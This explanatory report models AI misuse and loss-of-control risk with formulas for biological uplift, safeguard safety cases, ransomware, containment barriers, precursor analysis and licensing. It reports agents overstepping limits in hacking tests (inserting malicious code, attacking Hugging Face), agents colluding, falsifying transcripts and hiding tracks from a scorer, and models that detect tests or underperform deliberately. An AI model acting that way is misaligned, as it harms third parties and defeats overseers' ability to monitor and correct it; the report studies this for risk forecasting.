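The trial had only nine successes, too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so LLMs might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by about 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

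After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, in a statistical model to get a more precise estimate. This estimate suggests that LLMs multiply the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The clearest benefit was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded with LLMs and 55% without. People with LLMs were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, which could matter if a real attacker had longer than eight weeks.

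Multiplying AI's effects on the separate tasks in an attack can overstate its effect on the whole attack. Three tasks at 1.42 each would give 1.42³, or about 2.9, but the same model's direct estimate for the three core tasks together is only 1.32. One likely reason is that a single step where AI doesn't help can hold back the whole attack. LLMs often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for the DNA assembly task and did not help people finish it.

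Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found much more uplift on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, they gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is probably an odds ratio, since accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4. Novices with LLMs beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken without AI.

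The two studies measured different things. A novice can copy a correct answer from a chatbot into a test, but keeping cells alive takes skill that can't be copied. In the laboratory study, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Novices may also fail to notice when an LLM's answer is wrong. Even in the computer study, LLMs working alone often did better than novices using LLMs, so the novices weren't getting all the help the LLMs could give.

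These differences support the point, which Peppin and colleagues made before either study existed, that information is only an early step towards a biological attack. A person who knows what to do still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The earlier studies Peppin and colleagues reviewed that compared LLMs with the internet had found no clear increase in risk.

If u = s₁/s₀, the formula becomes Ns₀[1 + a(u − 1)], which makes it easy to see how much these results matter. The table keeps N, s₀ and a at their starting values.

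| Value of u | Source of the value | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No uplift | 0.0100 |
| 1.42 | Typical laboratory task, Hong and colleagues | 0.0116 |
| 2.62 | Upper end of the interval for that task | 0.0160 |
| 3.4 | Accuracy on computer tests, Zhang and colleagues | 0.0189 |
| 5 | Starting case (invented) | 0.0248 |

Neither study measured u, because nobody attempted a complete attack. Judging by the laboratory trial, five is too high for the AI of mid-2025, but it is harder to say whether it is too high now. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and the computer study used models of the same generation, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body that helped fund the laboratory trial, adds that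 AI agents combined with specialised biology software may have capabilities that don't show up when each is tested alone. A forecaster should therefore calculate the rate for several values of u and repeat the calculation after a trial of newer models.

### From safeguard tests to expected harm

q depends on how well safeguards work. In the computer study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This suggests a q of 0.30 could be far too low for those models, although someone answering test questions may look less suspicious than someone planning an attack.

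Clymer and colleagues offer a more systematic way to estimate what safeguards achieve. They set out a safety case for an AI assistant that could help novices do large-scale harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. In this one, they use the time people need to get past the safeguards to estimate expected harm.

The developer first asks experts how likely a novice is to succeed after spending a given time t on an attack, and how much time novices are willing to spend. If p(t) is the chance of success and f(t) describes how willingness to spend time is distributed among attackers, then

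expected harm per year = N × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where D is the average damage from a successful attack. The integral averages the chance of success over all attackers, including those who soon give up.

The developer then estimates p(t) for three situations, which are no assistant, an assistant without safeguards, and the same assistant with safeguards. For the last of these, the developer hires a red team, people who try to get past the safeguards under test conditions. They work through a set of harmful requests chosen by experts, and the developer records how long they take. Suppose a novice makes Q requests a week, and let E(k) be the extra time needed to get k requests past the safeguards. Then

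p_safeguarded(k/Q + E(k)) = p_unsafeguarded(k/Q)

An attacker using the protected assistant takes longer to reach the same chance of success. If work that took ten weeks with the unprotected assistant now takes twenty, some attackers will give up before the twenty weeks are over.

As an invented example, suppose every attacker has a 1% chance of success after working for the required number of weeks, and no chance before that.

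| | Weeks required | Attackers willing to spend that long | Average chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 30 | 4% | 0.04% |
| Assistant with safeguards | 20 | 8% | 0.08% |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10 | 20% | 0.20% |

With 20 attempts a year, the expected number of successes per year is 0.008 without the assistant, 0.016 with the assistant and safeguards, and 0.040 with the assistant but no safeguards. Safeguards therefore cut the assistant's added risk by three quarters, from 0.032 to 0.008 successes a year. If each success causes $10 billion of damage, the expected added harm falls from $320 million a year to $80 million.

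This result can also go into the misuse formula. The safeguarded assistant produces a quarter of the uplift that the unprotected one does, which is the same as giving a quarter of attackers unrestricted help, so the safety case would replace a with 0.25. This method doesn't sort attackers into those the model helps and those it refuses, which makes it more realistic when a determined person can eventually get past a refusal.

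Safeguards can fail after release, so Clymer and colleagues have the developer keep testing and fix or restrict the assistant within a month if the risk approaches the limit. When they simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards using their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the limit. An attack takes time to prepare, which gives the developer time to respond. The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that co-wrote the safety case, expects new ways around safeguards to appear during deployment and more people to try them, according to its summary *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

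The method relies on assumptions that Clymer and colleagues admit are partly false, such as that the number of attempts is fixed, that attempts are independent, and that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes. They argue that a developer can choose cautious values to compensate, but warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies needlessly. The method also works badly for harms that need only a few requests, since there is little time to react. It covers only novices with less than $30,000, so the risk from well-funded groups has to be estimated separately.

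For a regulator, the larger gap in the evidence is r. The safety case compares the world with and without one assistant, with any rival models present in both cases. A law that covers many developers also affects those rivals, so estimating r requires other evidence on how good the remaining models are and how easily attackers can get them.

### A ransomware model built with nine experts

Cybercrime is a better place to test this approach than biological weapons, because attacks happen all the time. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, mostly at the organisation SaferAI. In each, the expected annual damage is

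number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

N is the product of the first two factors. One of the nine models covers ransomware attacks on small businesses by moderately skilled criminals. The criminals break in through software exposed to the internet, lock the victim's files and threaten to publish stolen data. The researchers divided the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what hackers do. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so they estimated each step's chance of success, assuming the previous step had worked, and multiplied these chances to get the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

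Small improvements compound quickly when the probabilities of each step are multiplied together. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success (an invented figure), it succeeds 3.1% of the time. Raising each chance to 60% brings this to 7.8%, about two and a half times as high.

The researchers estimated the risk without AI from past incidents and had an expert review the numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* explains that the links between an AI system's capabilities and real harm are too complex to calculate directly, so the researchers asked experts how AI would change each factor. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part.

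The experts estimated each factor for an attacker with an AI that could complete a particular task on one of two hacking tests, so they did not have to guess what "advanced AI" means. There were ten factors and five tasks of increasing difficulty, so each expert made about 50 estimates. They followed the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters led the discussion between the two rounds of answers.

The experts expected AI with the capabilities of October 2025 to increase the damage, and AI that could complete every task on the tests to increase it much more. They disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the figure without AI. A few very high estimates also raised the average increase in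 risk above the middle half of the distribution.

Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five experts. Its estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The total increase in risk based on the human estimates could be more than ten times as large as the one based on the model's. This gap matters because the other eight scenarios rely on the simulated experts alone. The AI of October 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for simple phishing. It lowered the estimate in the other two, which the researchers attribute partly to the simulated experts giving ranges that were too narrow.

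The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their broader finding, that no single factor explained the increases across all scenarios, is still useful. In some scenarios, AI mostly increased the number of attackers, and in others it mostly made attacks more successful or more damaging. A formula that lets AI change only the chance of success would miss part of the risk.

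The SaferAI models also assume that every attacker has complete access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, either by getting past its safeguards or by using a modified open-weight model. In the misuse formula, that means a = 1. To compare licensing with open release using these models, a regulator would first have to add an estimate of how many attackers would have access under each policy.

### Hidden attempts, correlated terms and adapting attackers

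Most attempts are never observed. Murray and colleagues note that criminals say little about their operations and almost nothing about their failures, while victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations. For catastrophic attacks, even the successes are too rare to help much. In the starting case, 20 years without a success would have a 61% chance at a rate of 0.0248 a year and an 82% chance at 0.010, so we could hardly tell from such a record whether AI was making a difference.

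Fortunately, a comparison of two policies may not need N. If neither policy changes N, s₀ or u, the ratio of their rates is

[1 + a₁(u − 1)] / [1 + a₂(u − 1)]

where a₁ and a₂ are the shares of attackers who get help under each policy. Halving a from 0.37 to 0.185 lowers the risk by 30% whether there are 20 attempts a year or 200. The number of attacks prevented does depend on N, however. It is about 0.0074 a year with 20 attempts and 0.074 with 200, and this could decide whether the policy is worth its cost.

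Correlation between the terms is a bigger problem for the comparison. The formula multiplies the average share of attackers who get help by the average benefit of that help, which is correct only if the two are unrelated. Suppose 4 of the 20 attempts come from skilled attackers, who get help 85% of the time and gain 0.008 in their chance of success. The other 16 get help 25% of the time and gain 0.0005. (These figures are invented.) The averages are still 0.37 and 0.002, exactly as in the starting case. But the true rate is

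20 × 0.0005 + 4 × 0.85 × 0.008 + 16 × 0.25 × 0.0005 = 0.0392

which is 58% higher than the formula's 0.0248. The error would go the other way if skilled attackers were good at getting help but had little use for it. The evidence does not settle which is more likely. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience changed the benefit of LLMs for cell culture, but nearly all their participants were beginners. The SaferAI models show no clear link between attackers' skill and the uplift they get. The safest approach is to calculate a separate rate for each type of attacker and add them up.

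Attempts can also depend on one another. If one person finds a way around a model's safeguards and shares it, many attackers may get help at once. An average q of 0.30 could describe a model that always helps 30% of attackers, or one that helps nobody for 70% of the year and everyone for the other 30%. The expected number of successes is the same in both cases if attempts are spread evenly over the year. But if attackers wait for the second model's safeguards to fail before they start, more than 30% of them will get help.

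Attackers also change their methods. According to Murray and colleagues, the ransomware group Clop used to lock its victims' files as well as steal their data, but now increasingly just steals the data. A model of the earlier attack would include a step that the group no longer needs. Defenders adapt too, and companies that use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their software could lower both s₀ and s₁.

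r is the term most likely to change after a new rule. Few attackers have reason to look for a substitute while a popular chatbot still helps them, so data from that period may show a low r. Once the chatbot starts refusing, more of them will look, and some will tell others what they find. A forecaster who measures r before the rule and assumes it will stay the same makes the mistake Lucas warned about, and will probably overstate how much the rule reduces misuse.

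## Building a loss-of-control rate from its parts

The misuse formula starts with the number of people who try to do harm. Loss of control doesn't require any, so its formula starts with how often people put AI agents to work. Call each task that an agent carries out, from start to finish, a run. For a run to end in catastrophe, the agent has to take a serious action that its operators did not authorise, the operators have to fail to contain it, and the harm has to spread. This gives

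annual rate = N × p × c × g

where N is the number of runs a year, p is the chance that a run includes a serious unauthorised action, c is the chance that operators fail to contain such an action, and g is the chance that an uncontained action grows into a catastrophe.

Suppose agents complete a million runs a year, with p = 0.0001, c = 0.01 and g = 0.001. (These values are all invented.) Then

1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.001

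or one catastrophe every 1,000 years on average. The steps in between are easier to observe. These values imply 100 serious unauthorised actions a year, of which one escapes containment, so a regulator could discover that the estimate was badly wrong long before any catastrophe.

Licensing can lower p if the agency refuses models that misbehave in tests, and it can lower c if licences require developers to monitor their agents. A compute cap limits how capable agents become. Weaker agents are easier to stop, so a cap should lower c and g, and slower progress also gives researchers more time to reduce p. Open release probably raises N. It can also raise c, because a developer can't shut down copies running on other people's computers.

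### A record with no catastrophes

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to interpret a record of zero events. If each of n independent trials has a chance x of producing an event, the chance of seeing none is (1 − x)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of x at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − x) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small x, ln(1 − x) is close to −x, so the bound is about 3/n.

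A year of a million runs without a catastrophe therefore gives an upper bound of three in a million per run. At a million runs a year, that allows up to three catastrophes a year, which is 3,000 times the rate in the worked case. Waiting doesn't help much, because lowering the bound to 0.001 a year would take 3,000 clean years. The earlier terms are more practical to test, since about 30,000 clean runs would show that p is probably no higher than 0.0001.

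The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed an event if one had occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers studying the side effects of medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial's investigators looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero.

### Ten runs out of 122

The best public evidence on p comes from an accident. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge on seven AI models, 122 times in total. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

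| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | Upper bound of about 7% |

The upper bound for the five other models comes from applying the rule of three to their 44 runs combined. If the models shared those runs about equally, each had only about nine, and nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 28%.

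The overall rate of 8.2% is 820 times the p in the worked case, but it would be a mistake to substitute it for p. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the 8.2% is conditional on a regime without internet restrictions or those filters. That is closer to running downloaded weights than to using the products that companies sell. The 8.2% also includes some minor actions, while p counts only serious ones.

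The risk also depends on the task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, though some agents broke them even when they had what they needed. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains such a mistake and agents take serious unauthorised actions in 8% of those tasks (invented figures). These tasks alone would contribute 0.00008 to p, most of the 0.0001 in the worked case. Checking tasks before giving them to agents might reduce the risk with little effort.

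If the 122 runs were independent, the 95% interval around 8.2% would be roughly 4.5% to 14%. The true uncertainty is wider because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The rate can also change with each new model. In September, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models.

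### From small tests to deployment

Small tests can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that one query in 10,000 has a 50% chance of making a model do something dangerous, and all other queries are harmless. A developer who samples one answer to each of 1,000 queries has about a 95% chance of seeing no failures. After release, a million queries would produce about 50 failures.

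Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures by measuring how close a model came to failing in tests. For each test query, they estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is often tiny but rarely zero. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

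Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability exceeded by only one query in n. Jones and colleagues convert it to a score, −ln(−ln Q(n)), which should rise roughly linearly with ln n according to extreme value theory. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

Suppose, for illustration, that Q is one in a million at 100 queries and one in a thousand at 1,000. Its base-10 exponent has halved, from −6 to −3. If the straight-line trend holds, the exponent keeps halving with every tenfold increase in queries, so Q reaches about 3% at 10,000 queries and 18% at 100,000. A model that never failed in testing would then fail often on the worst queries users send.

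Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. The predictions were too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries, not just the most dangerous ones, was too low more than twice as often.

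They report that the method also works for power-seeking actions, which are closer to loss of control. But it assumes that test queries come from the same mix as real ones. For agents, that would mean running many long, expensive tasks like those customers request. AISI's single hacking challenge is far too narrow to meet that assumption.

### Barriers that fail together

Operators usually rely on several barriers to contain an agent, such as software that flags odd behaviour and a network that blocks outside connections. The barriers' failure rates can be multiplied only if the failures are independent, in which case two barriers that each fail 1% of the time would both fail 0.01% of the time.

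Suppose instead that a tenth of each barrier's failures have a cause that defeats both. Engineers call this common-cause failure. If f is the failure rate of each barrier and β is the shared fraction, then

chance that both fail = βf + [(1 − β)f]²

With f = 1% and β = 0.1, the chance that both barriers fail is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%, eleven times the estimate that assumes independent failures. Most of it comes from the shared causes, so a third barrier with the same weakness would barely help. In the worked case, adding a second barrier to the first would cut the annual rate from 0.001 to about 0.00011, whereas it would fall to 0.00001 if the failures were independent.

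Agents can also create shared causes by working together. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work in isolation. About 1,200 made contact with one another, and about 700 of those joined the attack. (If one company can launch that many agents for one set of experiments, the worked case's million runs a year is probably far too low for the whole world.)

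Counting this as 700 separate failures would be misleading. Suppose each of 700 agents has a 1% chance of escaping containment (an invented figure). If their chances are independent, at least one will almost certainly escape. If the barriers hold or fail for all of them together, there is a 99% chance that none escapes and a 1% chance that all 700 do. The expected number of escapes is seven in both cases, but 700 cooperating agents could do much more damage than seven working alone. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone, so g depends on how many agents escape together.

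They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. If an automated monitor and a human reviewer rely on the same transcript, one false entry can mislead both, so they are not fully independent barriers.

Forecasters shouldn't treat c as fixed either. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

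### Learning from near misses

The last term, g, is the hardest to estimate, because no uncontained action has yet grown into a catastrophe. Nuclear regulators have long faced a similar shortage of accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began studying near misses systematically in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to Sattison's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004).

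A precursor is an event that could have been one link in a chain leading to damage to a reactor's core. Analysts place it in an event tree, a diagram of what else would have had to go wrong, and calculate the chance that core damage would have followed. In its simplest form, the method adds up these chances and divides by the time observed:

rate ≈ (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₖ) / T

Here qᵢ is the chance that near miss i would have become an accident and T is the number of years of operation. The estimate can be above zero even if there has never been an accident.

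Analysts found 169 precursors in the records for 1969 to 1979 and estimated that severe core damage would occur about once in every 430 years of reactor operation. For 1980 and 1981, they estimated once in about 6,000 years. Precursors had become less dangerous but no rarer. Sattison credits more reliable equipment, extra protective features and less "coupling" of failures, meaning that barriers were less prone to fail together.

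The NRC now ranks these events by how much they raised the chance of core damage, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page. A fault generally counts as a precursor if the increase was at least one in a million, as important at one in 10,000, and as significant at one in 1,000. An older NRC report dates the last significant precursor to 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant had several faults at once.

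The ranking matters because a few events carry most of the risk, which a simple count of incidents would not show. The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, two of which account for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as one of the others.

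An AI regulator could use the same arithmetic. Suppose, using invented figures, that it learns of 22 incidents in a year and judges that 20 of them each had a one in 100,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe and the other two each had a one in 1,000 chance. The estimated rate is 0.0022 catastrophes a year, and the two riskiest incidents account for 91% of it.

Judging those chances is much harder for AI than for reactors. Engineers know how a reactor's pumps and generators depend on one another, but nobody has a tested event tree for an agent loose on the internet. AISI writes that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. That suggests the malicious code had a fair chance of getting through, but it doesn't show how far the harm would then have spread. Two experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of 100.

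Reporting is also worse for AI than for nuclear power. US law requires nuclear plants to report these events, and resident inspectors check that they do. AI companies have disclosed some incidents voluntarily. If the 22 in the example were only half the true number, and the missing ones were equally dangerous, the rate would double to 0.0044. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks outside investigators need, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and a way to search training data for similar incidents.

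Both July incidents happened during testing, so a regulator who counted only incidents involving released products would leave out the year's two best-documented near misses.

### Carlsmith's six stages

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, broke the risk down into six conditions rather than counting runs, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He estimated the probability of each condition, assuming the earlier ones were true, to get the probability that all six would be true by 2070. *AI probability trees*, a summary on LessWrong, gives his numbers.

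| Stage | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible to build AI that plans, understands the world and outperforms the best humans at advanced tasks | 65% |
| There are incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than ones that only seem aligned | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems cause $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Such systems permanently disempower humanity | 40% |
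| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each stage, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also tried a shorter version with three stages, to see whether the number of stages was driving the answer, and again got about 5%. A year after the original report, he raised his estimate to over 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his argument. Spread evenly over the years to 2070, 5% is about 0.1% a year and 10% is about 0.2%. (The first happens to equal the rate in the worked case, but only because of the values invented for it.)

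As in the ransomware model, small changes compound. If each of the first five probabilities were multiplied by 1.1, the result would be 8.3%. The product covers only one route to disaster. The Alignment Newsletter calls it a lower bound and reports that Carlsmith would add a couple of percentage points for scenarios that break his assumptions. Its editor, Rohin Shah, got 3% with his own numbers and later thought 4% was more accurate.

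The forecaster Eli Lifland objects in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that listing the steps that must all occur for a catastrophe makes safety seem like the default, since any one step can fail. He suggests asking instead what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. That may also require several things to go right, and multiplying their probabilities could give a high estimate of risk. The two approaches should agree if someone estimates every step correctly, so a large gap between their results suggests that some of the estimates are wrong.

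The 5% is an unconditional forecast, and policy could affect several of the stages, especially whether developers deploy a system that only seems aligned. Developers may be more willing to deploy such a system if they fear losing to a competitor.

### Rules that bind only some developers

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability equal to its own s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

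Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by choosing just under s − Δ, and this is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower will therefore race if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e

To stay ahead, the leader limits its safety level s to Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, or to 1 if its lead is larger than e. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8 (both invented), the leader chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the chance rises to 75%.

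Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger can increase with more teams, greater enmity between them and, more surprisingly, better information about how capable each team is.

The model can also cover a law that sets a minimum level of safety for the leader but cannot be applied to the follower, perhaps because the follower is abroad. In the table, the lead stays at 0.4 and enmity at 0.8.

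| Minimum safety required of the leader | Who wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 50% |
| 0.6 | Follower | 80% |
| 0.8 | Follower | 60% |
| 1.0 | Follower | 40% |

A moderate rule on the leader alone is worse than no rule here, because it stops the leader from matching the follower's shortcuts while the follower must still take large risks to win. A very strict rule slows the leader so much that the follower can win more safely. If the law requires a safety level of 0.8 from both teams, the follower can no longer cut corners, the leader can win even at full safety, and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

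Real competition is less extreme than the model, which assumes that one winner takes everything and that safety always slows developers down. Even in the model, a law binding only some developers would do no harm if the nearest unregulated rival were far enough behind. Still, anyone estimating p for a licensing regime needs to know how far behind that rival is and whether the law will narrow the gap.

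Barnett and Scher's ratings follow the same pattern. They rate the risk of loss of control high in two futures, both of which involve racing. They rate it medium where countries slow each other's progress by threatening sabotage, and low where countries jointly halt frontier development. These ratings come from reasoning similar to the model's, so they don't independently support it.

### Systems that plan around the barriers

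Precursor analysis comes from engineering, where most failures are accidental. But a sufficiently capable AI system might behave better when it is being tested and wait to act until a safeguard is switched off. Its behaviour in tests would then reveal little about p, and a value of c based on accidental failures would be far too low, because the system would look for a route past every barrier at once.

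This could badly mislead a forecaster. Suppose a strategic system takes one serious unauthorised action per million runs, and each such action has a 50% chance of leading to escape from containment, followed by a 10% chance of catastrophe if it escapes. At a million runs a year, the expected rate is 0.05 catastrophes a year. That is 50 times the rate in the worked case, even though this system has 100 times fewer incidents.

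The main reply is that the multiplication itself is still valid. The chance that several things all happen equals the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of each later one given those before it, whether the cause is rust or a plan. The mistake is to use estimates from random failures for a system that isn't random. A forecaster can instead calculate one rate for each kind of system and average them. If there is a 5% chance that agents are strategic in this way, the combined rate is

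0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0035

and nearly three quarters of it comes from the 5% possibility.

Developers can also measure containment without knowing a system's goals, by instructing an AI model to try to defeat the barriers in a sealed environment and recording how often it succeeds. This gives a more cautious value of c than waiting for accidents, but the value is still too low if a future system is better at escaping than the test model, or if the test model deliberately underperforms.

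The 5% is harder to check. In the Hugging Face case, agents tried to cover their tracks because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts, which shows they could plan around a check. But their aim was to pass a test, and they left enough evidence for investigators to reconstruct what happened. AISI cannot yet say when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Experts will therefore disagree about the 5%, and raising it to 10% would increase the combined rate to about 0.006.

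## Estimating risk under licensing

A forecaster estimating risk under a licensing law needs to know which developers and models the law covers, how well the law's test separates dangerous models from safe ones, how many developers comply, and where users and developers go if they are refused. AI licensing is too new to provide much evidence on any of these.

### Which developers need a licence

Legislators often use a developer's size to decide whether a law covers it. New York's RAISE Act, which requires transparency but no licence, covers AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Baker Botts reports that Anthropic's draft bill would cover developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The budget test matters because a well-funded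 laboratory can build a dangerous model before it has any customers.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would let the US government order shutdowns, has gaps in its definition of a covered system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that a system must cost over $100 million to train and must have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A new system would have no revenue from the previous year, so the bill would apparently not cover it in its first months on the market. The bill also covers only systems offered to third parties, which would seem to exclude the unreleased model OpenAI was testing in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI disclosed that breach two days before the bill was introduced.

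A fixed threshold can also catch more developers than legislators intended. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) points out that a threshold set at today's most advanced models will later include the ordinary models of smaller firms. He would regulate the leading companies instead of individual models, which would also cover everything they build for internal use. Rep. Pramila Jayapal's proposed charter system would license the right to be an AI company. But her framework doesn't define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), so a forecaster could not yet say who would need a charter.

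### What the test lets through

Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, and the licensing test stops 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. (All figures in this section's worked examples are invented.) For 1,000 models, the results are as follows:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Approved | 10 | 855 | 865 |

About 1.2% of the approved models are dangerous (10 of 865), down from 5% without the test. But 70% of the refused models were safe (95 of 135), because safe models are much more common to begin with. Developers could truthfully complain that most refusals were mistakes, even though the test removed most of the dangerous models.

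In general, if d is the share of models that are dangerous, t the share of those that the test stops, and f the share of safe models it stops, then

P(dangerous | approved) = d(1 − t) / [d(1 − t) + (1 − d)(1 − f)]

A developer may be able to resubmit a refused model. If the attempts were independent, a dangerous model would have about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of passing at least one of three tests. If every model were allowed three attempts, about 2.5% of approved models would be dangerous. In practice, a model that fails once will probably fail again for the same reason, unless the developer has learned how to pass the test without fixing the problem.

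The test may also miss the most dangerous models. Suppose 5 of the 50 dangerous models detect the test and behave well until it is over. If each of these carries 20 units of risk and each of the other 45 carries 1, the total risk is 45 + 5 × 20 = 145 units. A test that stops 40 of the 45 catches 80% of the dangerous models but removes only 40 units, or 28% of the risk.

An agency could estimate t by having researchers plant dangerous behaviour in some models and checking how many of them its testers catch. If the testers caught 40 out of 50, the 95% interval for t would run from about 67% to 89%, and between 0.6% and 1.9% of approved models would be dangerous. This method works only if real dangers resemble the planted ones.

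The quality of the test also depends on who runs it. The US government's testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In November 2026 the US centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. A forecaster who assumes t is 80% should ask whether an agency in that condition could achieve it.

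### Misuse under licensing

In the starting case of the misuse formula, regulated models help 30% of attackers (q = 0.30), 10% of those they refuse find a substitute (r = 0.10), and there are 0.0248 successful attacks a year. Suppose licensing reduces q to 0.05. If r stays the same, the share of attackers who get help is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145, and the rate is

20 × (0.0005 + 0.145 × 0.002) = 0.0158

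which is 36% lower. But if displacement raises r to 0.30, the share who get help is 0.335 and the rate is 0.0234. The reduction is now only 6%, and most of the gain is gone.

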